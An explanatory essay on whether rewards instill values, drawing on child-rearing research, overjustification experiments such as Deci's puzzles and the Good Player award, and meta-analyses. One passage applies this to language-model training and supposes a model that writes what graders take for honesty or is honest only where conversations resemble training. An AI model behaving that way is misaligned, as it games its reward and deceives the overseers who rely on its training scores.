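# Do rewards instill values? Evidence from child rearing, the overjustification effect and machine training

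## What it would mean for a reward to instill a value

Parents, teachers and clinicians reward children for good behavior, partly to get the behavior and partly in the hope that the children will come to care about behaving well. Whether rewards can have this second effect is an old question in developmental psychology. Psychologists have studied it through laboratory experiments, reward programs in homes and schools, and studies that follow families for years. Economists have also run experiments on payments and fines. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from rewards too, so the people who build them now face a version of the same question.

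Suppose a preschool teacher gives a four-year-old girl a sticker each time she shares a toy, and after two weeks she shares more often. She could have become more generous, but other explanations fit equally well. She may have learned to share when stickers are on offer, or when an adult is watching, since an adult was always there when she got a sticker. Or she may now share because she has noticed that it makes the other child happy.

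In *Principles of Effective Parenting*, Grusec (2019) writes that the motives behind a kind act include empathy, the hope of a favor in return, a wish to show mastery, a desire to follow social norms, a sense that concern for others is part of who one is, and routine, when frequent repetition has made the act automatic. A child can have several of these motives at once. As long as the stickers keep coming, a girl will behave much the same whichever of them she has.

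Only some of them amount to a value. Grusec defines values as beliefs that carry emotion and motivate behavior. A person who values honesty, for example, is disturbed by dishonesty and acts accordingly. By this definition, a girl who shares because she feels bad when her playmate has nothing is closer to having a value than one who shares because she believes it will earn her a sticker. Grusec adds that children construct values out of many experiences rather than simply receiving them from their parents, and cites evidence that behavior can itself help to form values. Stickers might therefore get a girl to share often enough to discover what sharing is like, and she might then come to value it. Evidence that she started sharing for stickers would not show whether she values sharing now.

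### Two things called reward

People use "reward" to mean two things. Reinforcement is a consequence that follows an act and makes it more likely in future, whether or not the learner expected it. An incentive is a reward or penalty announced beforehand, which a person can take into account when deciding what to do. If a teacher gives a girl a sticker for sharing without having promised one, and the girl then shares more, the sticker has reinforced sharing. If the teacher announces in the morning that everyone who shares will get a sticker, the offer is an incentive, and it can change what children do before anyone receives a sticker. A classroom sticker chart usually both reinforces sharing and acts as an incentive.

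B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who did most to develop the theory of reinforcement, distrusted the everyday word "reward". He wrote, "People are rewarded, but behavior is reinforced" (*Upon Further Reflection*, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2020). He defined a positive reinforcer purely by its effect, as any stimulus that strengthens the behavior that produces it (*Science and Human Behavior*, Chapter 12 extract, B. F. Skinner Foundation). By this definition, a sticker reinforces nothing if it leaves the girl's sharing unchanged, even if she adores it. Skinner even denied that workers work "in order to be paid", if that means that Friday's pay affects Tuesday's behavior. In the same passage of *Upon Further Reflection*, he explained that they work to avoid being dismissed and losing the money.

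An incentive depends on a person's ability to anticipate a reward, as when a worker thinks on Tuesday about being paid on Friday. Its effect depends on what the person understands about the offer, which may include a guess about why someone is making it, such as "They must be paying me because this is unpleasant." Reinforcement doesn't require this understanding, so a finding about announced prizes may not hold for unannounced ones, even when the prize is the same.

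Intrinsic motivation is the desire to do something for its own sake, as when a child draws because she likes drawing. An extrinsic reward is a benefit separate from the activity, such as money, a prize or praise.

Having a value is different from being intrinsically motivated to act on it. A child may not much enjoy giving away half of her last biscuit, but do it anyway because she thinks she should. Ryan and Deci (2000) therefore argue in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* that some extrinsic motivation reflects outside control and some reflects genuine self-regulation. Their later review, *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (2020), treats well-internalized extrinsic motivation, like intrinsic motivation, as a form of autonomy.

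Internalization means coming to hold a standard as one's own, so that it guides conduct without outside reward or supervision. It is usually contrasted with compliance, which means doing what is asked because of the consequences. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman drew this distinction in the 1950s and placed a third process, identification, between the two. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes identification as going along with someone to maintain a relationship that matters to one's sense of self. For example, a girl might share because her adored teacher does, and stop caring about sharing when she changes schools. Until then she would believe in sharing, but her belief would depend on her attachment to the teacher.

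### Four tests of internalization

Nobody can observe a value directly. What researchers can do is look at conduct in conditions where mere compliance ought to fail. Four such conditions recur in the literature:

1. The behavior persists when the rewards stop.
2. It appears in new situations, where nobody has rewarded it.
3. It appears when nobody is watching.
4. It survives a temptation to do otherwise.

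The girl would pass all four if she kept sharing after the teacher put the stickers away, shared with a cousin at home, divided the crayons fairly while the teacher was out of the room, and gave up her turn with the one toy she badly wanted.

The oldest criterion for whether a value has been instilled is how a person behaves when no one is watching. Societies cannot post a monitor beside every citizen, and the monitors would need monitoring too. Maccoby (1992), in *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children*, gives this as a reason why researchers who study child rearing kept returning to self-regulation, under labels such as conscience, resistance to temptation, internalization of values and "out-of-sight compliance". Researchers can measure out-of-sight compliance. Maccoby also reports that the parental methods associated with obedience in the parent's presence differ from those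 associated with obedience in the parent's absence, so the two are worth measuring separately.

Kelman based a 1958 experiment on the same idea. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control things the listeners needed, another seemed attractive, another seemed expert and trustworthy, and the last seemed none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would supposedly see, one that only reminded them of the speaker, and one that did neither. Kelman reports that the powerful speaker influenced the students' answers only when they thought the speaker would see them, and the attractive speaker only when the students had the speaker in mind. The expert, trustworthy speaker influenced their answers under all three conditions. The experiment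 measured adults' stated opinions after a single recording, which are very different from a child's conduct over years. But it does show that one message can produce changes of opinion that look alike when people are observed and differ when they aren't.

Each test can mislead when used alone. Persistence, for example, doesn't require conviction. If the girl has shared at snack time every day for a term, she may keep sharing out of habit. Reinforced behavior also tends to outlast its rewards for a while, particularly when the rewards were occasional, and a child who hopes the stickers will return has a reason to keep sharing.

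Sharing in new situations is also imperfect evidence that the girl values sharing, since she may think she could get stickers at her cousin's house too. And valuing sharing does not mean sharing everything with everyone. Grusec, drawing on earlier work on prosocial behavior, notes that a helper has to judge whether the other person needs and deserves help, and whether giving it would demand too much. Kelman expected internalized conduct to be more flexible and more idiosyncratic than conduct that depends on outside pressure. A girl who gives her lunch to anyone who asks could be applying a rule too broadly.

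Sharing is hard to test in private because it requires a second child, who may tell others what happened. Researchers therefore often use other tasks. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, describe asking young children to leave certain objects alone, to keep at a mundane chore, or to play a game by its rules, all without surveillance. Even then, a child may suspect that her mother will find out, and the experimenter cannot be sure what the child suspects.

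Temptation tests do not separate caring from self-control. Kochanska and Aksan identify "effortful control", the capacity to suppress a dominant response in favor of a weaker one, as a likely basis for children's ability to follow rules. Children differ in this capacity from their second year. A girl who cares about her playmate may still grab the toy because she cannot hold back, while a more restrained girl may leave it alone for no moral reason. Kelman also accepted that competing values and the demands of the moment can override internalized standards, so a single lapse is weak evidence that the value is missing.

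Such measures agree only partly with one another. Kochanska and Aksan followed families in three studies of about 100 each. In one analysis, they examined children's unsupervised conduct on the three tasks and their distress after causing damage or hurting someone, in the third and fourth years of life. Two moderately correlated factors fitted the data best, one for conduct and one for emotion, and both were moderately stable over the year, so the measures did capture something general. But the two factors accounted for less than half of the variation in each measure, and the rest was specific to that measure or was error. A single measure taken on one afternoon therefore reveals rather little about a child's values, and many of the best-known experiments on reward rely on just such a measure.

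### Watson, Skinner and the first contrary experiments

The modern form of the question goes back to behaviorism, which tried to explain behavior through observable stimuli and responses instead of thoughts and feelings. Its founder, John B. Watson, came to treat learning as almost the only force in a child's development. He offered to take any healthy infant at random and train it for any occupation, even beggar or thief. Horowitz (1992), in *John B. Watson's Legacy*, points out that people who quote this boast usually leave out the next sentence: "I am going beyond my facts and I admit it".

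Watson was less cautious in advising parents in *Psychological Care of Infant and Child*, a manual published in 1928, after he had left the university for advertising. The book had little to do with rewards like stickers. Watson believed that displays of love got in the way of good development, and he wanted children to be independent and unemotional. He told parents not to hug their children or let them sit in their laps. If they must, they could kiss them once on the forehead at bedtime, and they could shake hands in the morning. Hektoen International (2023) puts sales at 100,000 copies within months, but Reese (2013), in *Influences of John B. Watson's Behaviorism on Child Psychology*, found no cited sales figures to support the book's reputation as a bestseller. Skinner wrote that Watson later publicly regretted the book (*Cumulative Record*, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2024).

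Watson had been interested in how children acquire emotional reactions, such as fears, by association, but Skinner concentrated almost entirely on how the consequences of a behavior strengthen or weaken it. In *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*, an excerpt from a 1953 book, Skinner named education, the family and the clinic among the fields in which people constantly change one another's behavior by arranging reinforcing consequences. He had already imagined a whole community run on such principles in the novel *Walden Two* (1948). His followers applied these principles in classrooms and institutions, and one result was the token economy, in which good behavior earns tokens that can be exchanged for goods or privileges.

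According to Maccoby's summary, this theory held that habits could be unlearned once they no longer received external reinforcement, and that early habits were no harder to unlearn than late ones. If the girl's sharing outlasted the stickers, something else had to be reinforcing it, perhaps her playmate's thanks. The theory left little room for a standard that the child held without reinforcement.

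By the 1960s, several findings had cast doubt on the account. A study of nearly 400 families, which Maccoby had worked on, found so few links between the child-rearing practices parents reported and their children's personalities that the researchers published almost nothing on the subject. Albert Bandura showed that children could learn new behavior by watching someone else, without any reinforcement. He thought consequences governed what children performed but not what they learned. Attachment research found that infants whose parents responded to their crying came to cry less, whereas a simple reinforcement theory predicts that they would cry more.

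In an early experiment on reward, done for a dissertation published in 1953, Kelman gave seventh-graders a message about comic books that went against their own opinions, then asked them to write essays giving their views. He strongly instructed some pupils to side with the message and promised them an attractive reward for doing so. He gave others much more freedom. The pupils under pressure conformed most in their essays, but the freer group changed its opinions more on a later questionnaire. Because the pressured pupils got both firm instructions and a reward, the result cannot show which of the two limited the change in their private opinions.

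In the early 1970s, psychologists began to report that people who had expected and received a reward for something they already enjoyed showed less interest in it once the rewards ended. This became known as the overjustification effect. Reinforcement theory could easily explain why interest would return to its original level when the rewards stopped, but a fall below that level was much harder to explain. The experiments measured enjoyment of pleasant activities, though, so applying their results to sharing, honesty or other conduct that parents hope to teach required a further inference.

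### The same question for language models

Developers train a language model, a program that produces text, in stages. First, an algorithm has the model predict each next word or piece of a word in enormous quantities of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, kind or cruel. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or documents, such as conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The result is a policy, the trained system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The score is reinforcement in the sense given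 above, since the model receives no prize and the method works whether or not the model has any information about the scoring. If the model does have such information and takes it into account when choosing an answer, the score is also an incentive. Developers who give high scores to honest answers are then in much the same position as the teacher with the stickers. The model's policy could be to answer honestly, to write whatever graders take for honesty, or to be honest only where a conversation resembles training, and the developers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

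## Theories of what a reward does to the motive behind an act

At least five psychological theories bear on whether the girl with the sticker chart will keep sharing when her teacher puts the stickers away. In operant theory, her sharing is a product of its past consequences. In the other four, the stickers can also change something else, such as her explanation of why she shares or how much she enjoys it, but these theories differ on when that change is for the worse.

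### Operant theory

Behaviorism dominated psychology when Edward Deci published his first experiments on reward in 1971 (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019, *Beyond Reinforcement*). In operant theory, Skinner's version of behaviorism, stickers given for sharing reinforce it. When the stickers stop, sharing gradually becomes less frequent again, which behaviorists call extinction.

Skinner explained interest in the same way. In *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*, he wrote that a person's "interest" in a writer or a kind of food refers to a probability of behaving in certain ways, which results at least partly from that behavior's consequences. To test whether a consequence matters, he recommended alternately supplying and withholding it and watching whether the behavior comes and goes. If the girl shares only in the weeks when there are stickers, the stickers probably maintain her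 sharing.

Behaviorist theory also explains enjoyment through reinforcement. If a child draws for an hour without a prize, a behaviorist counts the effects of drawing itself, such as lines appearing on the paper, as reinforcers. Stickers add another reinforcer, but the basic theory doesn't imply that they should make the lines less reinforcing.

A teacher who wants the sharing to last can smile and thank the girl while handing over each sticker. In secondary reinforcement, an event that regularly accompanies a reinforcer becomes a reinforcer itself. The smile and thanks may therefore keep the girl sharing for a while after the stickers run out. The teacher can also fade the stickers, giving one for every act of sharing at first, then for every third, then at unpredictable intervals. The girl then gets used to sharing without getting a sticker every time.

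Fading a reward works best if something else then maintains the behavior. Children who share tend to get thanks, invitations to play and a turn with other people's toys. Behavior therapists call such consequences natural, and contrast them with arbitrary ones like stickers. *The Real and Imagined Harmful Effects of Rewards* (1998) discusses this distinction and notes some surprising agreement between behavior therapists and self-determination theorists, who are usually critical of rewards. Behavior analysts call it a "behavioral trap" when social reinforcement of this kind keeps a new behavior going. But according to an abstract reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, these traps were too poorly understood for practitioners to use.

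A new behavior also doesn't always spread to other people and places unaided. Stokes, in *This Week's Citation Classic*, writes that therapists frequently have to plan for that spread as part of the treatment. VanDeVelde (2003), in *Intrinsic Motivation, Extrinsic Motivation and the Process of Learning*, retells a story about a boy whose parents used a reward system to improve his behavior at the dinner table. It worked well until the family's first meal at a nice restaurant, where he picked up a crystal glass and asked, "How many points not to drop this?" The psychologist Mark Lepper told the story in a lecture as an example of the harm of relying too much on rewards. A behaviorist could reply that the parents had never phased out the points or planned for restaurants.

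Operant theory predicts that the girl will return to roughly her earlier rate of sharing, unless thanks or games take the place of the stickers. Behaviorists have suggested that a person's rate may fall below that level because they tire of an activity after doing so much of it, or because withholding an expected reward acts like a punishment. Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*, mention another possibility, that the activity seems worse by comparison once the rewards stop. Such falls should be temporary, so it matters how long after the last reward an experimenter measures interest.

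### Self-perception and overjustification

The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1965. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, the theory holds that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. They depend on this evidence most when their inner feelings are weak or unclear. A man who has never considered whether he likes brown bread may decide that he must, since he eats it every day.

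A girl who shares when nobody has offered her anything can conclude that she likes sharing. If she shares with a sticker chart in front of her, the stickers are enough to explain why she did it, and she may give less weight to her own liking. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett turned this reasoning into the overjustification hypothesis in 1973. In their account, a girl who starts out enjoying sharing comes to see it as a way of getting stickers, so she has less reason to share once the stickers stop.

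The overjustification hypothesis is narrower than the popular idea that rewards kill interest. Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976), in *Overjustification in a Token Economy*, restrict it to activities that already interest the person somewhat, and to conditions where the person can plainly see that the activity is a means to a reward. Researchers must then measure interest in a setting where the person expects no reward. They complained that some critics had been testing a "straw-man" version. Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005) similarly describe the rewards that early experiments found harmful as superfluous, salient and contingent on the activity.

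Greene and colleagues also argue that a reward's effect depends on the information it conveys. The girl may learn from it why she is sharing, how good she is at it, or whether more rewards are likely. A prize for doing something especially well should therefore do less damage than a prize for merely doing it, and might even increase interest. An unexpected prize should do little of this damage, because the girl didn't know about it when she shared and so can't have shared to get it.

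According to this theory, a girl who shared gladly before the chart went up may share less after it comes down than she did at the start. If she hardly ever shared, she had little interest to lose. Greene and colleagues point out that token economies usually enroll people who seldom behave in the desired way, although these people may still have some interest in doing so.

Self-perception can also help a child. *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* (2002) tests the related idea that a child's willing compliance with her mother affects how she sees herself morally, and that this view of herself then guides her conduct. If the girl shares often and barely notices the stickers, she may come to think of herself as someone who shares.

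A child rewarded for sharing may also draw a conclusion about sharing instead of about herself, namely that it is probably unpleasant if adults have to reward it. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later built formal models around inferences like this.

### Cognitive dissonance and minimal sufficiency

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people feel uneasy when they notice that their thoughts or actions conflict, and that they can relieve the unease by changing what they think. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell another person that a very dull task was enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students paid only $1 could relieve their unease by deciding that the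 task had not been so dull.

Suppose the girl wants to keep a toy but gives it up for one small sticker. The sticker hardly explains why she gave up something she wanted, but she can resolve the conflict by deciding that her friend's turn mattered more. If the teacher had offered her a bicycle, the bicycle would have explained her choice, and she would have had no conflict to resolve. The same reasoning applies to threats. Elliot Aronson and Carlsmith reported in 1963 that a mild threat lowered preschoolers' liking for a forbidden toy, while a severe one did not.

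Lepper combined these ideas with overjustification in what he called the minimal sufficiency principle. Under this principle, an adult who wants a child to internalize a standard should use just enough pressure to get the child to comply, so that she has to supply part of the reason herself. She can attribute her compliance entirely to the reward or threat if the pressure is stronger than that, and if it is too weak, she disobeys and may then look for reasons why she was right to. Unlike the overjustification hypothesis, the principle covers acts that a child dislikes at first, which makes it more relevant to moral training.

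The principle is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance how much pressure is just enough for a particular child. After a failure, one can always say the reward was too big or too small. An experimenter can avoid this problem by making sure children offered a small reward and children offered a large one comply equally often, then comparing what they do later.

Bem thought that the dissonance experiments could be explained without discomfort. A stranger who heard a student praise a task in return for $1 would infer that the student liked it, and Bem argued that the student reasons in the same way. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that such inferences depend on where observers direct their attention. Those who concentrated on the person cited intrinsic motivation, and those who concentrated on the situation cited extrinsic motivation. A large, bright sticker chart beside the toy shelf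 presumably draws a child's attention to the situation.

### Self-determination theory

Deci and Richard Ryan put less weight on explanation and more on psychological needs. Their cognitive evaluation theory, which later became part of self-determination theory, holds that intrinsic motivation depends on feeling competent and on feeling that one's actions are one's own. A reward can affect both feelings. It has a controlling side, which presses the person toward a particular act, and an informational side, from which she learns that she has done well. Her motivation falls if she experiences the controlling side more strongly and rises if she experiences the informational side more strongly.

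This applies to words as well as prizes. "You found a way for everyone to build" tells the girl that she did something well. "Good, you shared, as you should" also praises her, but it adds pressure.

*Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fang, Gerhart and Ledford, 2013) sets out the predictions for different kinds of reward. If every child gets a sticker at the end of the day regardless of conduct, the stickers should have no effect on intrinsic motivation. A sticker for each act of sharing will generally reduce it, because the child will feel controlled. A sticker for sharing particularly fairly will feel even more controlling, but the child also learns from it that she is good at sharing, which offsets some of the harm.

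Self-determination theory extends this account to things that people do without enjoying them. *Recognition for Positive Behavior as a Critical Youth Development Construct* describes its four kinds of extrinsic motivation, which run from least to most autonomous. For the girl, they would look like this:

- **External regulation:** she shares to get the sticker.
- **Introjected regulation:** she shares to keep her good opinion of herself, and would feel ashamed if she didn't.
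- **Identified regulation:** she shares because she thinks it is important that everyone gets a turn.
- **Integrated regulation:** sharing fits with her other aims and with the kind of person she wants to be.

A girl at the first stage will stop sharing when the stickers stop. At the second, she may keep sharing even when she is alone with the other child, because she now pressures herself. Deci and Ryan (1987) apply the distinction between control and support for autonomy to such events inside a person, as well as to what other people do. Introjection is a problem for tests of internalization that rely on unsupervised conduct, because a child who fears her own disapproval may pass as easily as one who cares about fairness. Praise can also lead to introjection. *Recognition for Positive Behavior* notes that children may come to connect praise with their own worth.

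Deci and Ryan expect choice and other support for autonomy to move a child toward the later stages, and expect pressure to hold her back. Her age also limits how far she can progress. Laurin and Joussemet (2017), drawing on work by Claire Kopp, write that babies begin to comply with requests between 12 and 18 months but acquire self-control only at about 24 months.

General interest theory, developed by Robert Eisenberger and colleagues, holds that a reward for meeting a clear standard shows people that the task matters and that they can do it. The reward should therefore increase their intrinsic motivation and make them feel more in charge, rather than controlled. Fang and colleagues favor this view, and cite a study by Fang and Gerhart of white-collar workers at eight Taiwanese companies. Workers whose pay depended more on individual performance were more interested in their work, by 0.38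 standard deviations for each standard deviation of performance pay. But the study also found that workers who felt in control of their lives tended to join companies with such pay, so it is unclear how much of the interest came from the pay. Because the study covered only adults, it is also weak evidence about how rewards affect young children.

### The reward-learning framework

Bardach and Murayama reject the sharp division between extrinsic rewards and interest. In the reward-learning framework they review, enjoyment is itself a reward, and people learn from it much as they learn from money or food. They point to brain-imaging studies in which both kinds of reward activate the same network, particularly the ventral striatum.

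The simplest models of this type update an expectation after each experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

Suppose the girl gets 2 units of enjoyment from sharing and 5 from a sticker. While she receives stickers, the value she expects from sharing rises toward 7. After they stop, it falls toward the enjoyment she still gets from sharing. If that is still 2, the expected value returns toward 2. If sharing has led to better games and she now gets 4 units of enjoyment from it, the expected value falls only toward 4. Under the equation, it can fall below 2 only if the stickers have also reduced her enjoyment of sharing.

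Bardach and Murayama write mainly about school learning and describe a loop that can sustain itself. A pupil notices a gap in her knowledge, expects that filling it will be rewarding, and finds the answer. The satisfaction makes her more likely to seek answers again. Knowing more also reveals new gaps, makes the subject seem more important and makes further learning easier. A pupil with no interest doesn't enter this loop on her own, but stickers can get her started, after which the learning may become rewarding in itself. They call this change "motivation transformation".

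Effort may become rewarding by a similar route. Bardach and Murayama cite experiments in which people who had been rewarded for mental effort became more willing to take on demanding tasks, even with no prospect of further reward. They also cite a study in which people who were promised a bonus expected the next task to be less pleasant, but enjoyed it more than people with no bonus. That result counts against a simple version of self-perception theory, although other researchers have found the opposite. Bardach and Murayama acknowledge that there is still little direct evidence for motivation transformation.

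They accept that rewards can undermine interest once the loop is running. A conspicuous reward may make a person wonder whether she is taking part because of it, which distracts her from enjoying the activity. Rewards should therefore continue only until the loop is running. This advice has the same weakness as minimal sufficiency. Without a separate way to tell when the loop has started, a fall in interest could mean that the rewards stopped too early or too late.

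Bardach and Murayama's framework is about school learning, but it suggests that stickers could help a reluctant girl discover that sharing makes play better, and could distract a girl who already knows this. The framework also conflicts with Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory, in which extrinsic motivation can become fully internalized without ever turning into intrinsic motivation. Bardach and Murayama think that extrinsic motivation can become intrinsic.

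### Does the learner have to explain its own behavior?

Operant theory, which Skinner developed largely with rats and pigeons, doesn't require the learner to explain its own behavior. In self-perception theory, the learner has to notice what it did, identify possible causes and judge which was enough to produce the act. In dissonance theory, it has to notice a conflict between what it wants and what it does, and feel uncomfortable about it. Self-determination theory requires less reasoning, but the learner must still experience a reward as pressure or as information. In the reward-learning framework, a learner can learn from reward without explaining its own behavior, but the account of how rewards undermine interest relies partly on such explanations.

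It is uncertain how much of this explaining children do. Arie Kruglanski and colleagues asked 36 fifth-graders who had received rewards why they had played some games. Only two mentioned the reward, although the rewards had reduced the children's interest. The children may have made the inference without being able to report it, or the rewards may have lowered their interest in some other way. Fang and colleagues report that undermining is more serious in children than in college students, which is surprising if undermining requires sophisticated reasoning about causes.

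Young children might use a simpler rule. Lepper and others found in 1982 that children come to believe the first of two activities is the dull one when they must do it before being allowed the second, as with clearing the table before dessert. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect of rewards on later interest did not differ from zero. Perhaps some of these people explained their own behavior to themselves less, but they may also have had little initial interest in the activities.

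### Where the predictions conflict

The table gives each theory's prediction for a person's motivation after the rewards stop. Some entries require a little extrapolation, because not every theory addresses every case.

| Reward and task | Operant | Self-perception | Dissonance and minimal sufficiency | Self-determination | Reward learning | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prize, enjoyable task | Returns to earlier level | Falls | Falls, as no prize was needed | Falls if the prize feels controlling | Falls if the prize distracts from existing interest | **Yes** |
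| Unexpected prize, enjoyable task | Returns to earlier level | No fall | No fall | Little change | Unclear | Little |
| Praise for doing well | Lasts if praise continues elsewhere | Can rise, as a sign of competence | Unclear | Rises, unless the praise is controlling | Can rise, as a sign of competence | **Partly:** can the gain outlast the praise? |
| Large or small prize, disliked task | No advantage for the small prize | Small prize leaves more liking | Small prize leaves more liking, if it is enough | Depends on which feels more controlling | Depends on which gets the person started | **Yes** |
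| Expected prize, dull task | Returns to earlier level unless natural consequences take over | Little interest to lose | Can rise if the prize is barely enough | Little interest to lose; values need support for autonomy | Can rise if the task becomes rewarding | **Yes** |

The theories conflict most clearly over an expected prize for an enjoyable task, where only operant theory predicts no lasting fall in interest. An experimenter can make the test more precise by promising some children a prize and giving others the same prize as a surprise. Both groups do the same activity and receive the same reward, so a difference in their later interest would have to come from knowing about the prize beforehand.

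## Laboratory experiments on rewarding activities people already enjoy

Psychologists first tested these predictions with money and puzzles. In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), Edward Deci asked how paying a boy who enjoys mowing lawns would affect his enjoyment of it. The boy will presumably mow while the money lasts, so Deci needed a way to measure enjoyment without asking people about it.

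His solution was the free-choice measure, the time a person spends on an activity when nobody offers a reward and there are other things to do. Most later experiments on the subject use some version of it.

### Deci's puzzles and headlines

Deci's first experiment used Soma puzzles, in which the player fits blocks together to match a drawing. Twenty-four students came for three sessions on separate days. Halfway through each session, the experimenter told the student they could keep solving puzzles, read a magazine or do anything else, then left for eight minutes, supposedly to choose more puzzles. An observer secretly timed how long the student spent on the puzzles.

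In the second session, Deci offered half of the students $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told this group that the budget had covered only one day of payments. The other students never heard about money. The table shows the average number of seconds each group spent on the puzzles during the eight-minute breaks.

| Group | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
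| Paid in the second session | 248 | 314 | 199 |
| Never paid | 214 | 206 | 242 |

The paid students ended about 50 seconds below their starting point, while the unpaid students ended about 28 seconds above theirs. Ryan and colleagues describe the unpaid group as falling slightly too, but agree that the paid group lost more. Operant theory would have predicted a return to about 248 seconds. But the difference between the groups was only marginally significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large slightly more often than the usual standard allows. The paid group also started higher, so some of its fall may have been a drift back toward the average. Students may also have felt they ought to keep working because the break came in the middle of a session.

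Deci's second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines on different schedules. After four weeks of ordinary work, he paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks, then told its members that the money had run out. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team barely improved after the payments ended and its members tended to miss work more often. Deci treated speed as a sign of interest, which is debatable because a writer who enjoys writing headlines might spend longer on them. Each condition had only one team, so a single discouraged member could have produced much of the difference.

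The third experiment repeated the first with praise in place of money. When students solved a puzzle, the experimenter told them how well they had done. When they failed, the experimenter told them that the puzzle was very hard and that they had been making good progress. The praised students spent as much free-choice time on the puzzles as before, while the unpraised students spent less.

Critics soon attacked these experiments. Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, discussed several problems with Deci's methods. Ryan and colleagues, who belong to Deci's own school, have since written that all three experiments had too few participants, that several of the findings were only trends, and that a journal would very probably reject the paper today. They think the paper mattered because it gave psychologists the free-choice measure and a new idea to test with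 it.

Deci improved the design in experiments he published in 1972. He assigned students to conditions at random and measured their free-choice time once, straight after the session. As before, students he paid for solving puzzles spent less of that time on them than unpaid students did. Students he paid just for turning up did not, which suggests that the harm came from tying the money to the puzzles. Praise seemed to increase men's interest but not women's, a difference Deci had not predicted.

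### The Good Player award

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known experiment on overjustification in 1973. They ran it with children aged three to five at a nursery school at Stanford University. Teachers put out felt-tip markers and paper, a new activity in the classroom, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how long each child drew with them. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, the researchers kept only the children who had shown the most interest, about half of the group. The final sample was 51 children.

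An adult then took each child to another room to draw with the markers for about six minutes. The researchers had divided the children at random into three groups:

- **Expected award:** the adult showed the child a "Good Player" certificate, with a gold star and a ribbon, and asked whether the child would like to draw some pictures to win one.
- **Unexpected award:** the adult asked the child to draw without mentioning the certificate, then gave the child one at the end.
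- **No award:** the child drew pictures and received no certificate.

One to two weeks later, the markers reappeared in the classroom, and nobody mentioned awards. The expected-award children spent 8.6% of their free-choice time drawing with the markers, about half as much as the no-award children (16.7%) and the unexpected-award children (18.1%). Judges who did not know which group each child was in also gave lower ratings to the pictures that the expected-award children had drawn during the six minutes.

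The unexpected-award group makes the result much easier to interpret. Those children got the same certificate and later drew about as much as children who had received nothing, so the harm came from knowing about the award beforehand, as the overjustification hypothesis predicts.

The experiment does not show why the promise had its effect. The children may have concluded that they drew for the certificate, as Lepper's team believed. They may have enjoyed drawing less while hurrying to win the certificate, which would fit their poorer pictures. Or they may have learned that adults sometimes offer certificates for drawing, and waited for another offer.

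Lepper's team also gave each child only one award, while a child with a sticker chart gets dozens. Behavior analysts have argued that people are unlikely to lose interest when they repeatedly receive effective rewards for meeting reasonable standards.

### How similar evidence produced opposite headlines

By the early 1990s, researchers had run about 100 experiments of this kind, with many different rewards and tasks. Several teams averaged the results in meta-analyses. Researchers usually express the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Here a negative *d* means that rewarded people later showed less interest than unrewarded people.

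Judy Cameron and David Pierce, of the University of Alberta, published a meta-analysis in 1994 and concluded that rewards did not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. They wrote that teachers had no reason to resist incentive systems, and they recommended abandoning Deci and Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory. They did find that rewards were harmful in one condition, when a tangible reward was promised regardless of how well the person performed. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) wrote that once a teacher stopped giving such rewards, pupils would like their schoolwork as much as other pupils did, but might spend slightly less time on it in a free period.

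They described this as a narrow set of circumstances that teachers could easily avoid, but it includes many sticker charts and the Good Player award.

Lepper and two colleagues objected that asking about the overall effect of rewards was "fundamentally meaningless". Cameron and Pierce replied that others were already claiming the overall effect was negative. They quoted a leading psychology textbook that drew the moral, "A reward a day makes work out of play." This was a fair complaint about the textbook, but it doesn't justify averaging all the experiments together. Suppose researchers reward people for an interesting puzzle in ten experiments and find a *d* of −0.4 in each, then reward people for a dull task in ten others and find +0.3 in each. The average is −0.05, which suggests that rewards make no difference, although they made a difference in all twenty experiments. If researchers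 had happened to run fifteen of the puzzle experiments and five of the others, the average would suggest that rewards do harm.

The same thing happens when researchers pool different kinds of reward. Praise tends to raise later interest and promised prizes tend to lower it, so the average effect depends on how many experiments used each.

Even researchers who distinguished between types of reward could disagree about how to classify them. Tang and Hall, in *The overjustification effect* (1995), combined 256 effect sizes from 50 experiments. They found support for overjustification in the situations where the theory predicts it, across ages, measures and designs, but less support for its prediction that rewards make no difference in other situations. They also found that rewards for good performance reduced free-choice time, while Cameron and Pierce had found no such effect. Cameron and Pierce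 attributed this difference mainly to classification. They argued that six of the seven experiments Tang and Hall had classed as rewarding good performance had rewarded people for doing the task, however well they did it.

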